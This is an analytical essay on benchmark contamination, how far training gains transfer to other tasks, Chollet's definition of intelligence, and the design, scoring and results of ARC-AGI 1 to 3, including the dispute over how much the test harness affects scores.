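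Contamination is subtler when the training data contains problems that are worded differently from a test problem but require the same solution. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for such problems in the published training data of the language model Olmo 3. They found at least one match for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a test from the programming site CodeForces. The CodeForces figure is a minimum, because they searched only 1% of the data from the first and largest stage of training. The standard filters for removing test questions from training data, combined, caught 11% of the CodeForces matches and less than 1% of the MBPP ones.

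The team then trained Olmo on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by about as much on the other half, which the model had not practised. Testing it on held-out problems would therefore not have revealed that it had trained on reworded ones. In a more realistic experiment, where reworded problems appeared at roughly the rate found in real training data, scores on problems the models had not practised still rose by 10 to 11 points in three models.

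Olmo did not improve on TrueDetective, a related set of mystery stories, and Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that such gains mostly do not transfer to other benchmarks. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the gains, because Olmo scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing scores about 24%. A model that scores this close to chance can improve somewhat without its score changing.

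Some developers now check whether training tasks overlap with test tasks in meaning as well as wording. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a comparison of 1,535 training tasks, written to teach models to use a computer's command line, with 3,251 test tasks from a dozen groups of benchmarks. This kind of check can catch copied or disguised questions, but it cannot show whether a model that trains on the remaining tasks learns anything useful beyond command-line work.

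### How far reinforcement learning gains transfer

The best evidence that training on verifiable tasks can teach broader skills comes from testing models on kinds of work they weren't trained on. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, trained an open Qwen model on 363 tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, web browsers and other office tools. None of the tasks involved software engineering. The table gives the model's percentage scores before and after training.

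| Test | Kind of work | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 held-out tasks | Same collection as the training tasks | 10.0 | 27.5 | 17.5 |
| Toolathlon | Similar work, with some of the same tools | 22.2 | 31.8 | 9.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 20.5 | 26.3 | 5.8 |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service | 54.8 | 60.1 | 5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 | Choosing and using software functions | 55.7 | 59.2 | 3.5 |
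| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command-line work | 44.9 | 47.7 | 2.8 |

The average gain on the five outside benchmarks was 5.4 points, a little under a third of the gain on the held-out tasks. Points on different tests are not strictly comparable, and the held-out gain represents only seven more solved tasks, but the pattern is consistent with partial transfer. The model also ran a formal test of its work in 73% of attempts at the software tasks, up from 38%, although the reward did not explicitly encourage testing.

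Mehta and colleagues' results warrant caution because they work at Surge AI, which sells training environments, and they trained the model only once. They also began by training it to imitate 3,000 successful solutions from another model, Kimi K2.6. Some of the improvement may come from this imitation, and their experiment cannot separate it from the effect of reinforcement learning.

A more controlled comparison shows the limits of transfer. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 5,000 competition maths problems, with a program checking the final answers. Its score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 58.5% to 82.9%, even though the training included almost no programming. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to everyday requests with those of another model, its score rose from 4.3% to 29.9%. But the same model reached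 61.2% on AlpacaEval when the researchers trained it on conversations, graded by a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. A model trained on 46 times as many verifiable problems, from a wider range of subjects, reached only 30.3%.

The conversation-trained model also scored 79.2% on a standard maths test, almost the same as the maths-trained model's 79.8%. So most of the improvement in maths did not require practice on maths problems. This weakens the case that benchmark-like training makes models better, at least for small models with little previous training of this kind.

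Frontier labs may have less to gain from such transfer. One founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that maths tasks are easy to make, but that training on them does not carry over as well to other abilities. Both findings can be right if the first few thousand problems teach a model to reason carefully and later ones mostly teach it more maths. Yin and colleagues found that 1,000 problems were enough for most of the gain on verifiable tests.

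Transfer also depends on how developers design the training. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) recommends training environments that are rich in information and require complex planning. It found that letting a model reason step by step during training helped preserve its performance in unfamiliar areas. Training on example solutions beforehand made the model less likely to forget what it knew, but hurt its performance in areas the examples did not cover.

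The choice of test can hide transfer or make it look larger than it is. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, has five training tasks and five test tasks in each of its 24 groups. Its designers note that if the training tasks demonstrate the exact procedure needed in the test tasks, a model may just be reusing a template. If the training and test tasks have nothing in common, a model that fails to improve may have had nothing relevant to learn. The designers therefore spread rules across the training tasks and combine them in new ways in the test tasks.

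### Which gains bring AGI closer

Memorising a benchmark's answers, such as the fixes for a hundred old bugs, raises a model's score without bringing it closer to AGI under any of the usual definitions. It also uses time and computing power that the lab could have spent on something else.

Whether skills confined to one type of task bring AGI closer depends on how AGI is defined. Sutskever compares today's models to a student who becomes one of the best competitive programmers after 10,000 hours of practice. He expects a second student, who does very well after only 100 hours, to have the better career, because that student has a general ability the first may lack. Chollet's definition of AGI requires that ability, so more practice in more areas would not satisfy it.

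Under OpenAI's charter, AGI only has to outperform people at most economically valuable work, and enough narrow skills might add up to that. Patel suggested to Sutskever that labs could keep adding environments until they covered the work they cared about. The prices make this idea more plausible. A million tasks at $2,000 each would cost $2 billion, and the computing power to train on them would cost another $2.4 billion at Mechanize's estimate. But the people Barber and Denain consulted said the main difficulty was keeping quality high as the number of tasks grew. Some kinds of work also have no reliable automatic check. Even in coding, it is easier to check automatically whether the tests pass than whether the design is good.

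A narrow skill can also bring AGI closer indirectly. If training on bug-fixing tasks produces a better programming assistant, AI researchers can use it to run more experiments, even if the model has become no better at anything else. Under Chollet's definition, the model would be no closer to AGI, but researchers might build its successor sooner.

Skills that transfer bring AGI closer under both Chollet's definition and OpenAI's, although how much closer depends on what is still missing. A method can transfer even when the skill does not. ARC Prize gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Researchers outside OpenAI first used it as an add-on to existing models, and OpenAI later built the idea into o1. A lab that trains toward a benchmark may make a similar discovery and could then apply the method to unrelated problems.

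## How the designers of ARC-AGI define and score the distance to AGI

The designers of ARC-AGI wanted a test that nobody could pass by practising for it. In 2019, Chollet argued that a skill is only a product of intelligence, and that intelligence itself is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. ARC Prize bases its claims about the distance to AGI on this definition.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

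Chollet turned the definition into a formula. A simplified version is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

Value is how much the task matters to whoever makes the comparison, and skill is the level of performance that counts as solving it. The full formula also averages over the courses of training a system might go through, giving more weight to more likely ones.

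The other three terms refer to the shortest program that solves the task. Prior knowledge is the fraction of that program's information that the system already has before training. Experience is the relevant new information it gains from training, on the same scale. Generalisation difficulty is the fraction that the untrained system and the simplest program that handles every training example together don't supply. In one of Chollet's examples, a system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true, but it fails if −0.1 is also true. If the simplest rule from training also works in the test, the generalisation difficulty is zero, and solving the task adds nothing to the system's intelligence score.

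Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with prior knowledge of 0.2. One needs 0.3 of experience and the other needs 0.8. If we leave out value and skill, which are the same for both, the first scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 1 and the second scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5.

Nobody can do this calculation for a real system, because no algorithm can find the shortest program for every task. Chollet proposed using an approximation. He offered his definition as a guide for research and did not claim it was the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a question-and-answer commentary, doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts it as one sign of intelligence.

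The original benchmark measures only one term of the formula, skill, as the percentage of puzzles a system solves. The design is supposed to keep the other terms constant: every puzzle counts equally, every solver sees the same few examples, and the puzzles rely only on knowledge that everybody has. Chollet acknowledged that he had not measured the puzzles' generalisation difficulty.

Comparing solvers by their scores works only if they start with equal knowledge and practice. Chollet wrote in 2019 that nobody should use such a test on systems that know more than it assumes. Language models have trained on much of the web, and some have trained on the puzzles themselves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), OpenAI had used 75% of the public training puzzles to train the version of o3 that ARC Prize tested. A leaderboard shows how many puzzles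 such a model solves but not how much knowledge and practice it needed, which is the other half of Chollet's definition. Case and Danger's program, which has no neural network and no training on web text, solves 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Chollet's formula might rank it above a language model that solves more, but nobody knows how to measure the knowledge and practice that either one started with.

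### The grid puzzles

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to extend a diagonal line so that it bounces off a red obstacle. The solver has to produce the whole output grid, including its size, and one wrong square makes the answer wrong. Chollet originally allowed three tries.

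The bouncing line relies on what psychologists call core knowledge, the assumptions that people are born with or acquire very early. One is that objects hold together, persist and affect each other by touching. Others concern goals, small numbers and simple geometry, such as symmetry and whether one shape is inside another. The puzzles use no words, arrows or pictures of real things, so neither schooling nor reading the web should help much. Chollet acknowledged that psychologists have not settled which knowledge is innate, and that the puzzles might not capture it correctly.

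His first evidence that people could solve the puzzles was thin. Three people with high IQs tried them, and at least one solved each puzzle. ARC Prize tested ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but needs more steps of reasoning, on more than 400 untrained people. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes its tasks as feasible for "regular humans without special training", and ARC Prize set aside the hardest candidate tasks. ARC Prize made the new version partly because trying huge numbers of possible rules could solve up to half of the old puzzles. It concluded that many of those puzzles revealed little about general intelligence.

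### The games

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. Players can see which controls are available, but they have to discover what the controls do and how to win. One of the games, tu93, is maze-like, with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model played it with a coding tool. The model began with a program for finding its way through the maze, then added rules for combat, and finally modelled how the patrols moved. In tests, 9 of 13 people finished all nine levels.

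The benchmark has 135 games, 25 of them public. The private games are harder. The designers tried to make every game different from the rest. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. Chollet's formula also uses program lengths, but this test is more practical.

ARC Prize tested more than 450 members of the public in San Francisco, with about ten people trying each game. It paid them for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. It kept a game only if at least two people finished every level on their first attempt.

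ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) states, "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human figure means that some people finished each game, not that a typical player finished them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that players of the 25 public games finished every level in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. In 15 of those games, fewer than half of the players finished every level. They could probably have done somewhat better, since ARC Prize asked them to wrap up each game after 20 minutes. As The Decoder pointed out, ARC Prize scored the AI systems on a different scale, which also depends on how many actions they take, so the AI figure is not a completion rate.

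### How ARC-AGI-3 turns actions into a score

The version of *ARC-AGI-3* dated 20 April 2026 gives this formula for each level a system completes:

level score = [min(1.15, *h* ÷ *a*)]<sup>2</sup>

Here *a* is the number of actions the AI took and *h* is the human baseline. An action is a move that affects the game, so thinking does not count. At launch in March, the baseline was the action count of the second-best first-time player. ARC Prize switched to the median in April, partly because one lucky choice early in a level could set a standard that good play alone could not match. The median includes only people who finished the level, so it represents a typical successful player. If their number is even, ARC Prize uses the higher of the middle two counts.

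If the human baseline is 20 actions and the AI takes 40, the ratio is 0.5 and the score is 0.5<sup>2</sup>, or 25%. If the AI takes 16, the ratio is 1.25, which the cap reduces to 1.15. The report's formula then gives about 132%, but its text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give the maximum as 115%.

A game's score is the average of its level scores, with level 1 counting once, level 2 twice and so on. Unfinished levels score zero, and extra credit for speed cannot make up for them. The benchmark score is the average over all games. The table shows two imaginary systems playing a game with five levels.

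| Level | Weight | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 25% |
| 2 | 2 | 100% | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 4 | Unfinished | 25% |
| 5 | 5 | Unfinished | 25% |
| Whole game | 15 | 25% | 25% |

Systems A and B have the same score but different weaknesses. A learned the early levels as efficiently as a person and then got stuck, while B worked out the whole game but took twice as many actions as a person.

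Equal gains in score can also represent very different improvements, because ARC Prize squares the ratio of baseline actions to the system's actions to separate nearly human play from wasteful play. With a baseline of 20 actions, a system that goes from 100 actions to 40 gains 21 points, while one that goes from 40 to 20 gains 75. Squaring is reasonable for a ranking, but a system that scores 50% has a ratio of about 0.71, so it is already more than halfway to human efficiency.

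Counting actions brings the benchmark closer to Chollet's definition. In 2019 he suggested scoring systems by how much feedback they needed before they could solve a task reliably, and called this a more direct measure of intelligence. The number of actions is a rough substitute for experience, but it doesn't account for what a system knew beforehand or how long it thinks before each move. The human baseline may also be easier to match than it appears, because the players' $5 bonus did not depend on how many actions they took.

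### From unsolved tasks to a residual gap

*ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The designers reason that because untrained people can solve the benchmark's tasks using only core knowledge, a system that fails at them lacks some part of human learning ability, and that this missing part belongs to the "residual gap" between AI and AGI. The report calls this gap "definitionally a moving target" because whenever AI masters one kind of task, the designers look for another that people still find easy. Under the stopping rule Chollet gave in December 2024, AGI will be here once it is "simply impossible" to devise tasks that ordinary people find easy and AI finds hard. Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, uses the same rule.

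### Whether failure shows that AGI is absent

Under ARC Prize's definition, a system that cannot learn even one game that ordinary people pick up in ten minutes is not AGI, because it cannot acquire every skill that people can. It might still qualify as AGI under OpenAI's charter, since very few jobs require solving mazes without instructions.

But the failure has to come from a lack of ability, which can be hard to establish. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. Yet in July 2026, OpenAI noted that no frontier model on the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard had got past the first level of a game called cd82. Eight of the 11 people who tried the game had finished it. Sol completed all six levels once OpenAI turned on two settings that helped it remember earlier moves, so its low score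 was poor evidence that it could not work the game out.

ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should manage without special help, since people arrive at the testing centre with no training or tools. This is a good argument against coaching a model on the games, but a weaker one against the two settings, because people have functioning memories when they take the test.

It is also unclear which humans an AI has to match. ARC Prize counts a game as solvable if two of about ten people finish it, but a system needs to finish all 135 games for a perfect score. No participant did anything comparable, since people typically played about nine games in a session. If failing one game showed that a player lacked general intelligence, most participants would lack it. A system that solved 80% of the games might solve fewer than people can collectively and still be a better all-round player than any one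 of them. ARC Prize stresses that it did not select its players for ability. A motivated person with more time might finish nearly all the games, but the study did not test this.

These doubts matter most when scores are close to human level. In April 2026, ARC Prize published its human results under the line "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt". The best systems scored below 1% at the time. The choice of human players could not explain such a large gap between humans and models, although the way models kept track of a game could explain some of it.

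### Whether success shows anything beyond the test

In 2019 Chollet expected that if a program could solve ARC puzzles as well as people do, people could teach it a wide range of other tasks by showing it a handful of examples. His evidence was that people's scores on similar intelligence tests predict how well they do at all sorts of mental work.

But Chollet's own argument about chess is a reason to doubt this. He argued that skill at chess is evidence of general intelligence in people but not in machines. The same could be true of grid puzzles, so a correlation found among people may not hold among machines. Chollet saw this risk. He called his claims "highly speculative", compared them to Newell's hopes for chess, and listed the benchmark's unproven validity among its weaknesses.

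ARC Prize also argues from the history of its benchmarks. For years, making language models bigger barely raised their scores on ARC-AGI-1, but scores jumped when reasoning models arrived in late 2024. *ARC-AGI-3* says that ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark at the time to pinpoint this change, and that ARC-AGI-2 tracked the progress that made coding agents useful in 2025. This history is decent evidence that scores on the puzzles once depended on an ability that mattered elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about later models, whose scores may come partly from practice on similar puzzles.

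A high score may also partly reflect the ability of a system's developers. In the contest entry that scored 76% on the games, Frieder's agents test guesses about the rules with short bursts of actions. They keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. The agents learn the rules this way without training on the test games, which is the kind of learning ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to detect. But the developers built the system for the contest, so the score partly reflects their own understanding of how to learn a game. ARC Prize keeps specialised entries off its official leaderboard for this reason.

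ARC Prize says that success on its benchmarks would not prove a model is AGI, even if the model is general-purpose. In 2024 it described the original puzzles as "not an acid test for AGI". In September 2026, after GPT-6 Astra had beaten the human baseline on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress but did not call the model AGI. It pointed out that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals.

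Once frontier models understood how a game worked, they generally played about as efficiently as people. The designers had expected even an AI that could finish a game to need much more exploration than a person. Astra therefore meets the efficiency requirement in ARC Prize's definition of AGI, at least on these games. The definition also requires the ability to acquire any skill a human can, and 135 short games cover very little of that.

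### Whether a moving gap has a size

ARC Prize's claims imply that the gap between frontier models and human-level general intelligence has a size, not just that it exists. ARC Prize calls ARC-AGI "the only AI benchmark that measures our progress towards general intelligence", and its official leaderboard is meant to help the public sense how close frontier models are to the human level.

Chollet deliberately left the full range of possible ARC tasks without a formal definition, so there is no complete list to draw a fair sample from. A score of 40% means that a model solved 40% of the tasks the designers wrote, and they were looking for tasks that current models fail. When a new version comes out, the top score can drop to almost zero even though no model has got worse. We can't tell from today's scores whether AGI is one more version away or 20.

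Chollet and colleagues have said that future versions will focus on shrinking the gap "towards zero". The time people take to solve the tasks is a crude sign of whether it is shrinking. An average puzzle took about 30 seconds in ARC-AGI-1 and about 300 seconds in ARC-AGI-2, and the median successful attempt at an ARC-AGI-3 game took 8.1 minutes. If designers need longer tasks to find something AI cannot do, AI is probably catching up. But ARC-AGI-3 games have several levels, so their times are not directly comparable with those for single puzzles, and nobody has proposed a task length that would mark AGI.

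Chollet's stopping rule does not require measuring the size of the gap. Its weakness is that people can observe failed attempts to create a task, but not that creating one is impossible. ARC-AGI-2 was in development from 2022 and came out in 2025, so a long wait for the next version would prove little. ARC Prize also found that thinking up new games was often harder than programming them, so if its designers ran out of ideas, the reason might be the limits of their imagination.

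Several independent teams could make the rule testable by agreeing on what counts as easy, then searching for such tasks with a fixed budget and deadline. Their definition of easy would matter a great deal. Only one of the 25 public games in ARC-AGI-3 would qualify if at least 80% of untrained people had to be able to finish it, but ten would qualify if the threshold were 50%.

ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves. Both abilities are important, but few people would find tests of them easy. If the next benchmark measures what only exceptional people can do, an AI's failure on it will no longer be evidence that AGI has not been reached under Chollet's rule, which concerns tasks that are easy for regular humans.

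## What happened as each version of ARC-AGI was solved

Both before and after AI systems solved each benchmark, ARC Prize published its view of what the benchmark showed. Several of its predictions were right, but an important one about ARC-AGI-3 was wrong.

### ARC-AGI-1

Language models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Specialised programs did better. The program that won the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and entrants in the 2024 contest raised the record from 33% to 55.5%.

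In December 2024, *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) called ARC-AGI "the most important unsolved AI benchmark in the world". The paper argued that the benchmark measured the ability to generalise to new tasks, which it described as the essence of intelligence. About two weeks later, on 20 December, ARC Prize announced that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7%. A second run, using about 172 times as much computing power, scored 87.5%, above the contest's target of 85%. The first run cost about $26 per puzzle and the second $4,560, while a person would solve one for about $5. ARC Prize reserved its Grand Prize for efficient, open-source programs, so o3 could not win it.

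Chollet called o3 a "genuine breakthrough" and thought it was arguably close to human level on this kind of puzzle. He did not think it was AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks. Even the expensive setup left about 9% of the public puzzles unsolved. He predicted that o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, while a smart person with no training would score above 95%. He added that ARC Prize had said "dozens of times this year" that passing the benchmark would not prove a system was AGI.

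This is consistent with Chollet's 2019 paper, which listed the benchmark's unproven validity among its weaknesses. It is harder to reconcile with the report from two weeks earlier, because a near-human score should have meant more if the puzzles measured the essence of intelligence.

*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives another reason to discount the score, which is that ARC puzzles are a very specific kind of problem. Each has a single correct answer, and solving it means finding the simplest rule that fits the examples. This was equally true when GPT-4o scored 5%, so the objection does not depend on changing the standard after scores rose.

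It is also unclear how much training on ARC puzzles helped o3. OpenAI had trained it on public puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the one ARC Prize had tested.

### ARC-AGI-2

The 2025 contest moved to ARC-AGI-2 even though no eligible program had reached 85% on the old puzzles. Chollet's prediction proved cautious, since the leading models started at around 3%. In December 2025, ARC Prize announced a winning score of 24%, at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle. Chollet and his colleagues still had the heading "AGI remains unsolved. New ideas still needed." on their website.

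The 24% was the record for open programs working offline on a tight budget. Poetiq's refinement loop had already reached 54%, at a much higher cost, so the contest score understated what AI could do on the benchmark by more than half.

By March 2026, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* had described both puzzle benchmarks as effectively saturated. ARC Prize made 2026 the last year of the ARC-AGI-2 contest and guaranteed the Grand Prize to the best team, whatever its score. The guarantee wasn't needed, because four teams passed 85% on the private puzzles, as ARC Prize announced on 4 December 2026. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. According to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026), this was the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

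These results weaken the suspicion that AI could solve such puzzles only with huge spending on computing. Chollet had expected costs to fall dramatically over the following months and years, and they did. Two years after o3 used $4,560 of computing power per puzzle, Frieder's entry scored 87.22% on the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 using four graphics processors for 12 hours. Frieder credits many separate improvements, so it is less clear whether this took the new ideas that ARC Prize had called for.

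### The launch of ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-3 well before anyone had solved ARC-AGI-2. Chollet said in December 2024 that work had begun on a third benchmark with a completely different format, and a six-game preview followed in July 2025. The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs* quoted the project team: "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI."

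A small neural network won the preview contest with a score of 12.58%. It learned which actions changed the picture and tried as many of them as it could to find a winning combination.

When the full version came out on 25 March 2026, the best general-purpose model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.2% and xAI's Grok-4.20 scored 0.1%. ARC Prize described the gap as the difference between following instructions and being able to "genuinely explore, learn, and adapt" in a new setting. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of all three versions, similarly concluded that even systems that did well on the static puzzles lacked the ability to learn on their own that is central to human intelligence.

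On 1 May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* tried to explain the models' low scores by examining 160 recorded games and the models' reasoning. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18%, lower than its predecessor's score in March. In one game, Opus identified that one control rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but never combined the two to copy the target picture. In another, it finished the first level in 37 actions despite misunderstanding what clicking did, then got stuck on the second. GPT-5.5 mistook one game for Breakout. In a game about mirror images, it identified the right idea but kept switching to others, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

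ARC Prize thought the models failed because they could not build a working theory of a game. It expected agents to fail in much the same way on unfamiliar websites and office software.

### The harness dispute

Three months later, OpenAI offered a different explanation. Its newest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8%, even though it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous problem in graph theory. Sol had also beaten a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game that came out after its training data ended, so an inability to cope with new games was a less likely reason for its low score.

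OpenAI found that ARC Prize's harness caused much of the trouble. Reasoning models work through a problem in private text before they reply. The harness kept the replies, which could include short notes, but discarded the private reasoning after every action. Sol had a record of its actions but not of the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each move.

The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. Each picture of a game has 4,096 squares, so the record could hold about 40 pictures at most. In a long game, the model lost the record of its early experiments as well as its thoughts about them.

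OpenAI replaced both features with retained reasoning and compaction, the two settings it uses in its own products. Compaction summarises a long history instead of cutting it. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games, so Sol's new score was about four-fifths of the average tester's.

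This undermines a conclusion ARC Prize drew at launch. *ARC-AGI-3* took the success of one specially built harness as clear evidence that the format of the programming interface was not holding models back. But that success shows only that a good harness can work around the format. A model without one may do worse, as Sol did.

It also casts doubt on parts of the May analysis. A model that cannot read its earlier reasoning might well keep reconsidering what kind of game it is playing, as GPT-5.5 did. There is less reason to doubt the analysis of Opus 4.7, because OpenAI tested only its own models.

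The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize defended its standard setup as a fair way to compare companies. Chollet ruled out harnesses that developers had built for the benchmark or that contained knowledge of its format, but he accepted general-purpose settings that were available to every customer and not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if companies used different settings, but thought this acceptable as long as they reported the settings and the cost.

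Chollet's distinction is sensible, but a score from a company's preferred settings measures something different from a score under identical conditions, so neither can replace the other.

### Public and private games

The Decoder presented Sol's 38.3% as beating the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just scored, but the two scores came from different games. OpenAI had used the public games, while ARC Prize bases its official scores on 55 "semi-private" games, which it keeps secret except when it tests models over the internet. It reserves another 55 for the contest.

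The public games are easier, and developers can study them. With the same harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If the two settings had raised its score by the same proportion on both sets, Sol would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games, well below Opus 5. That is a rough guess, but it shows how mixing the sets could reverse the ranking.

The same problem arose with the original puzzles, where o3's cheaper run scored 82.8% on the public set and 75.7% on the semi-private set. OpenAI's comparison of Sol with and without the settings is sound because both runs used the same games.

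### GPT-6 Astra and the December results

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. With a "provider adapter" that retained the model's private reasoning and used compaction, Astra scored 99.9%.

ARC Prize ran each harness at six levels of reasoning effort, and these were the best results. The effort level hardly mattered with the adapter, and Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning turned off, but its scores with the standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. Every run with the adapter also cost less than every run without it.

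Many people compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the two scores came from different harnesses as well as different models. Under the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement, so Constantin's title overstates the harness's role. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored 38.3% on the easy public games and Astra scored 99.9% on the harder ones. To reach 99.9%, Astra needed both these settings and its greater ability.

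The table lists the main ARC-AGI-3 scores. The December figures come from ARC Prize's announcement of its 2026 results. "Provider's settings" means retained reasoning or similar features that a company offers all its customers.

| Published in 2026 | Model | Games | Standard harness | Provider's settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Semi-private | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | Semi-private | 0.43% | – |
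| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | 7.8% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | Semi-private | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | Semi-private | 81.2% | – |

The harness still makes a big difference to scores. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores far below Fable 5.2 in one column and almost perfectly in the other.

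Open programs have also improved a lot. Tufa Labs won the 2026 games contest with 72.56%. Frieder's entry had reached 75.56% on the leaderboard shown to contestants during the contest, but that score is not directly comparable with Tufa Labs' final result. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $700,000 for a score of 100%, and nobody has claimed the prize.

### The prediction about action efficiency

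Before the launch, ARC Prize expected the number of actions to keep distinguishing people from AI. But Astra used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize acknowledged that its hypothesis had failed for frontier models, though it still held for brute-force programs. It described the pattern as nearly binary, because a model plays with human-like efficiency as soon as it understands a game.

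This prediction mattered because ARC Prize had built its scoring around it. *ARC-AGI-3* lists several resources that an intelligent system should use sparingly, including data, time and computing power, but makes an "opinionated decision" to measure only actions. Astra does well on that measure and much worse on cost. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. ARC Prize estimates that human testers cost about $13 per game, plus $5 if they won.

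### Whether ARC Prize moved the goalposts

After Astra's result, while some technology executives declared that AGI had arrived, ARC Prize said it had always made clear that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI". The March technical report supports this, since it had already said that the moving gap "necessitates new versions" as AI improves.

ARC Prize also planned the second and third versions before their predecessors were solved, which suggests that they were not excuses made up after each defeat. It began work on ARC-AGI-2 in 2022, more than two years before o3's result, and on ARC-AGI-3 before ARC-AGI-2 was released.

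ARC Prize had earlier said, on its page about interactive benchmarks, that AGI will have arrived once somebody builds a system that "matches the learning efficiency of humans". By ARC-AGI-3's measure of learning efficiency, Astra did better than humans. ARC Prize can reply that it meant learning in general, not only in these games. That defence is reasonable, but it means the benchmark could never have shown that the condition was met.

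ARC Prize made other changes after the launch that helped the models. It switched to the easier human baseline in April, when the best scores were still below 1%. In March it had said that official scores would not use a harness designed for the games, and it tested every model through the same minimal interface. Since September, after a complaint from OpenAI, it has also reported results with companies' own settings alongside those with the standard settings.

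ARC Prize also appears to have relaxed a spending limit. In June, its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* showed only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, according to the leaderboard's notes. The cheapest Astra run cost $17,332. If ARC Prize had wanted to keep scores low, it could have enforced that limit and refused to use the adapter.

### ARC-AGI-4 and invention

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It targets what ARC Prize calls the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones.

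The broad aim of this change of direction was public before the benchmark was solved, but the design of the next benchmark was not yet settled. The March technical report said that machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still well out of reach, and Case and Danger's contest paper already describes ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation. In September, when Astra had almost solved the games, ARC Prize was still working out what the next benchmark should measure.

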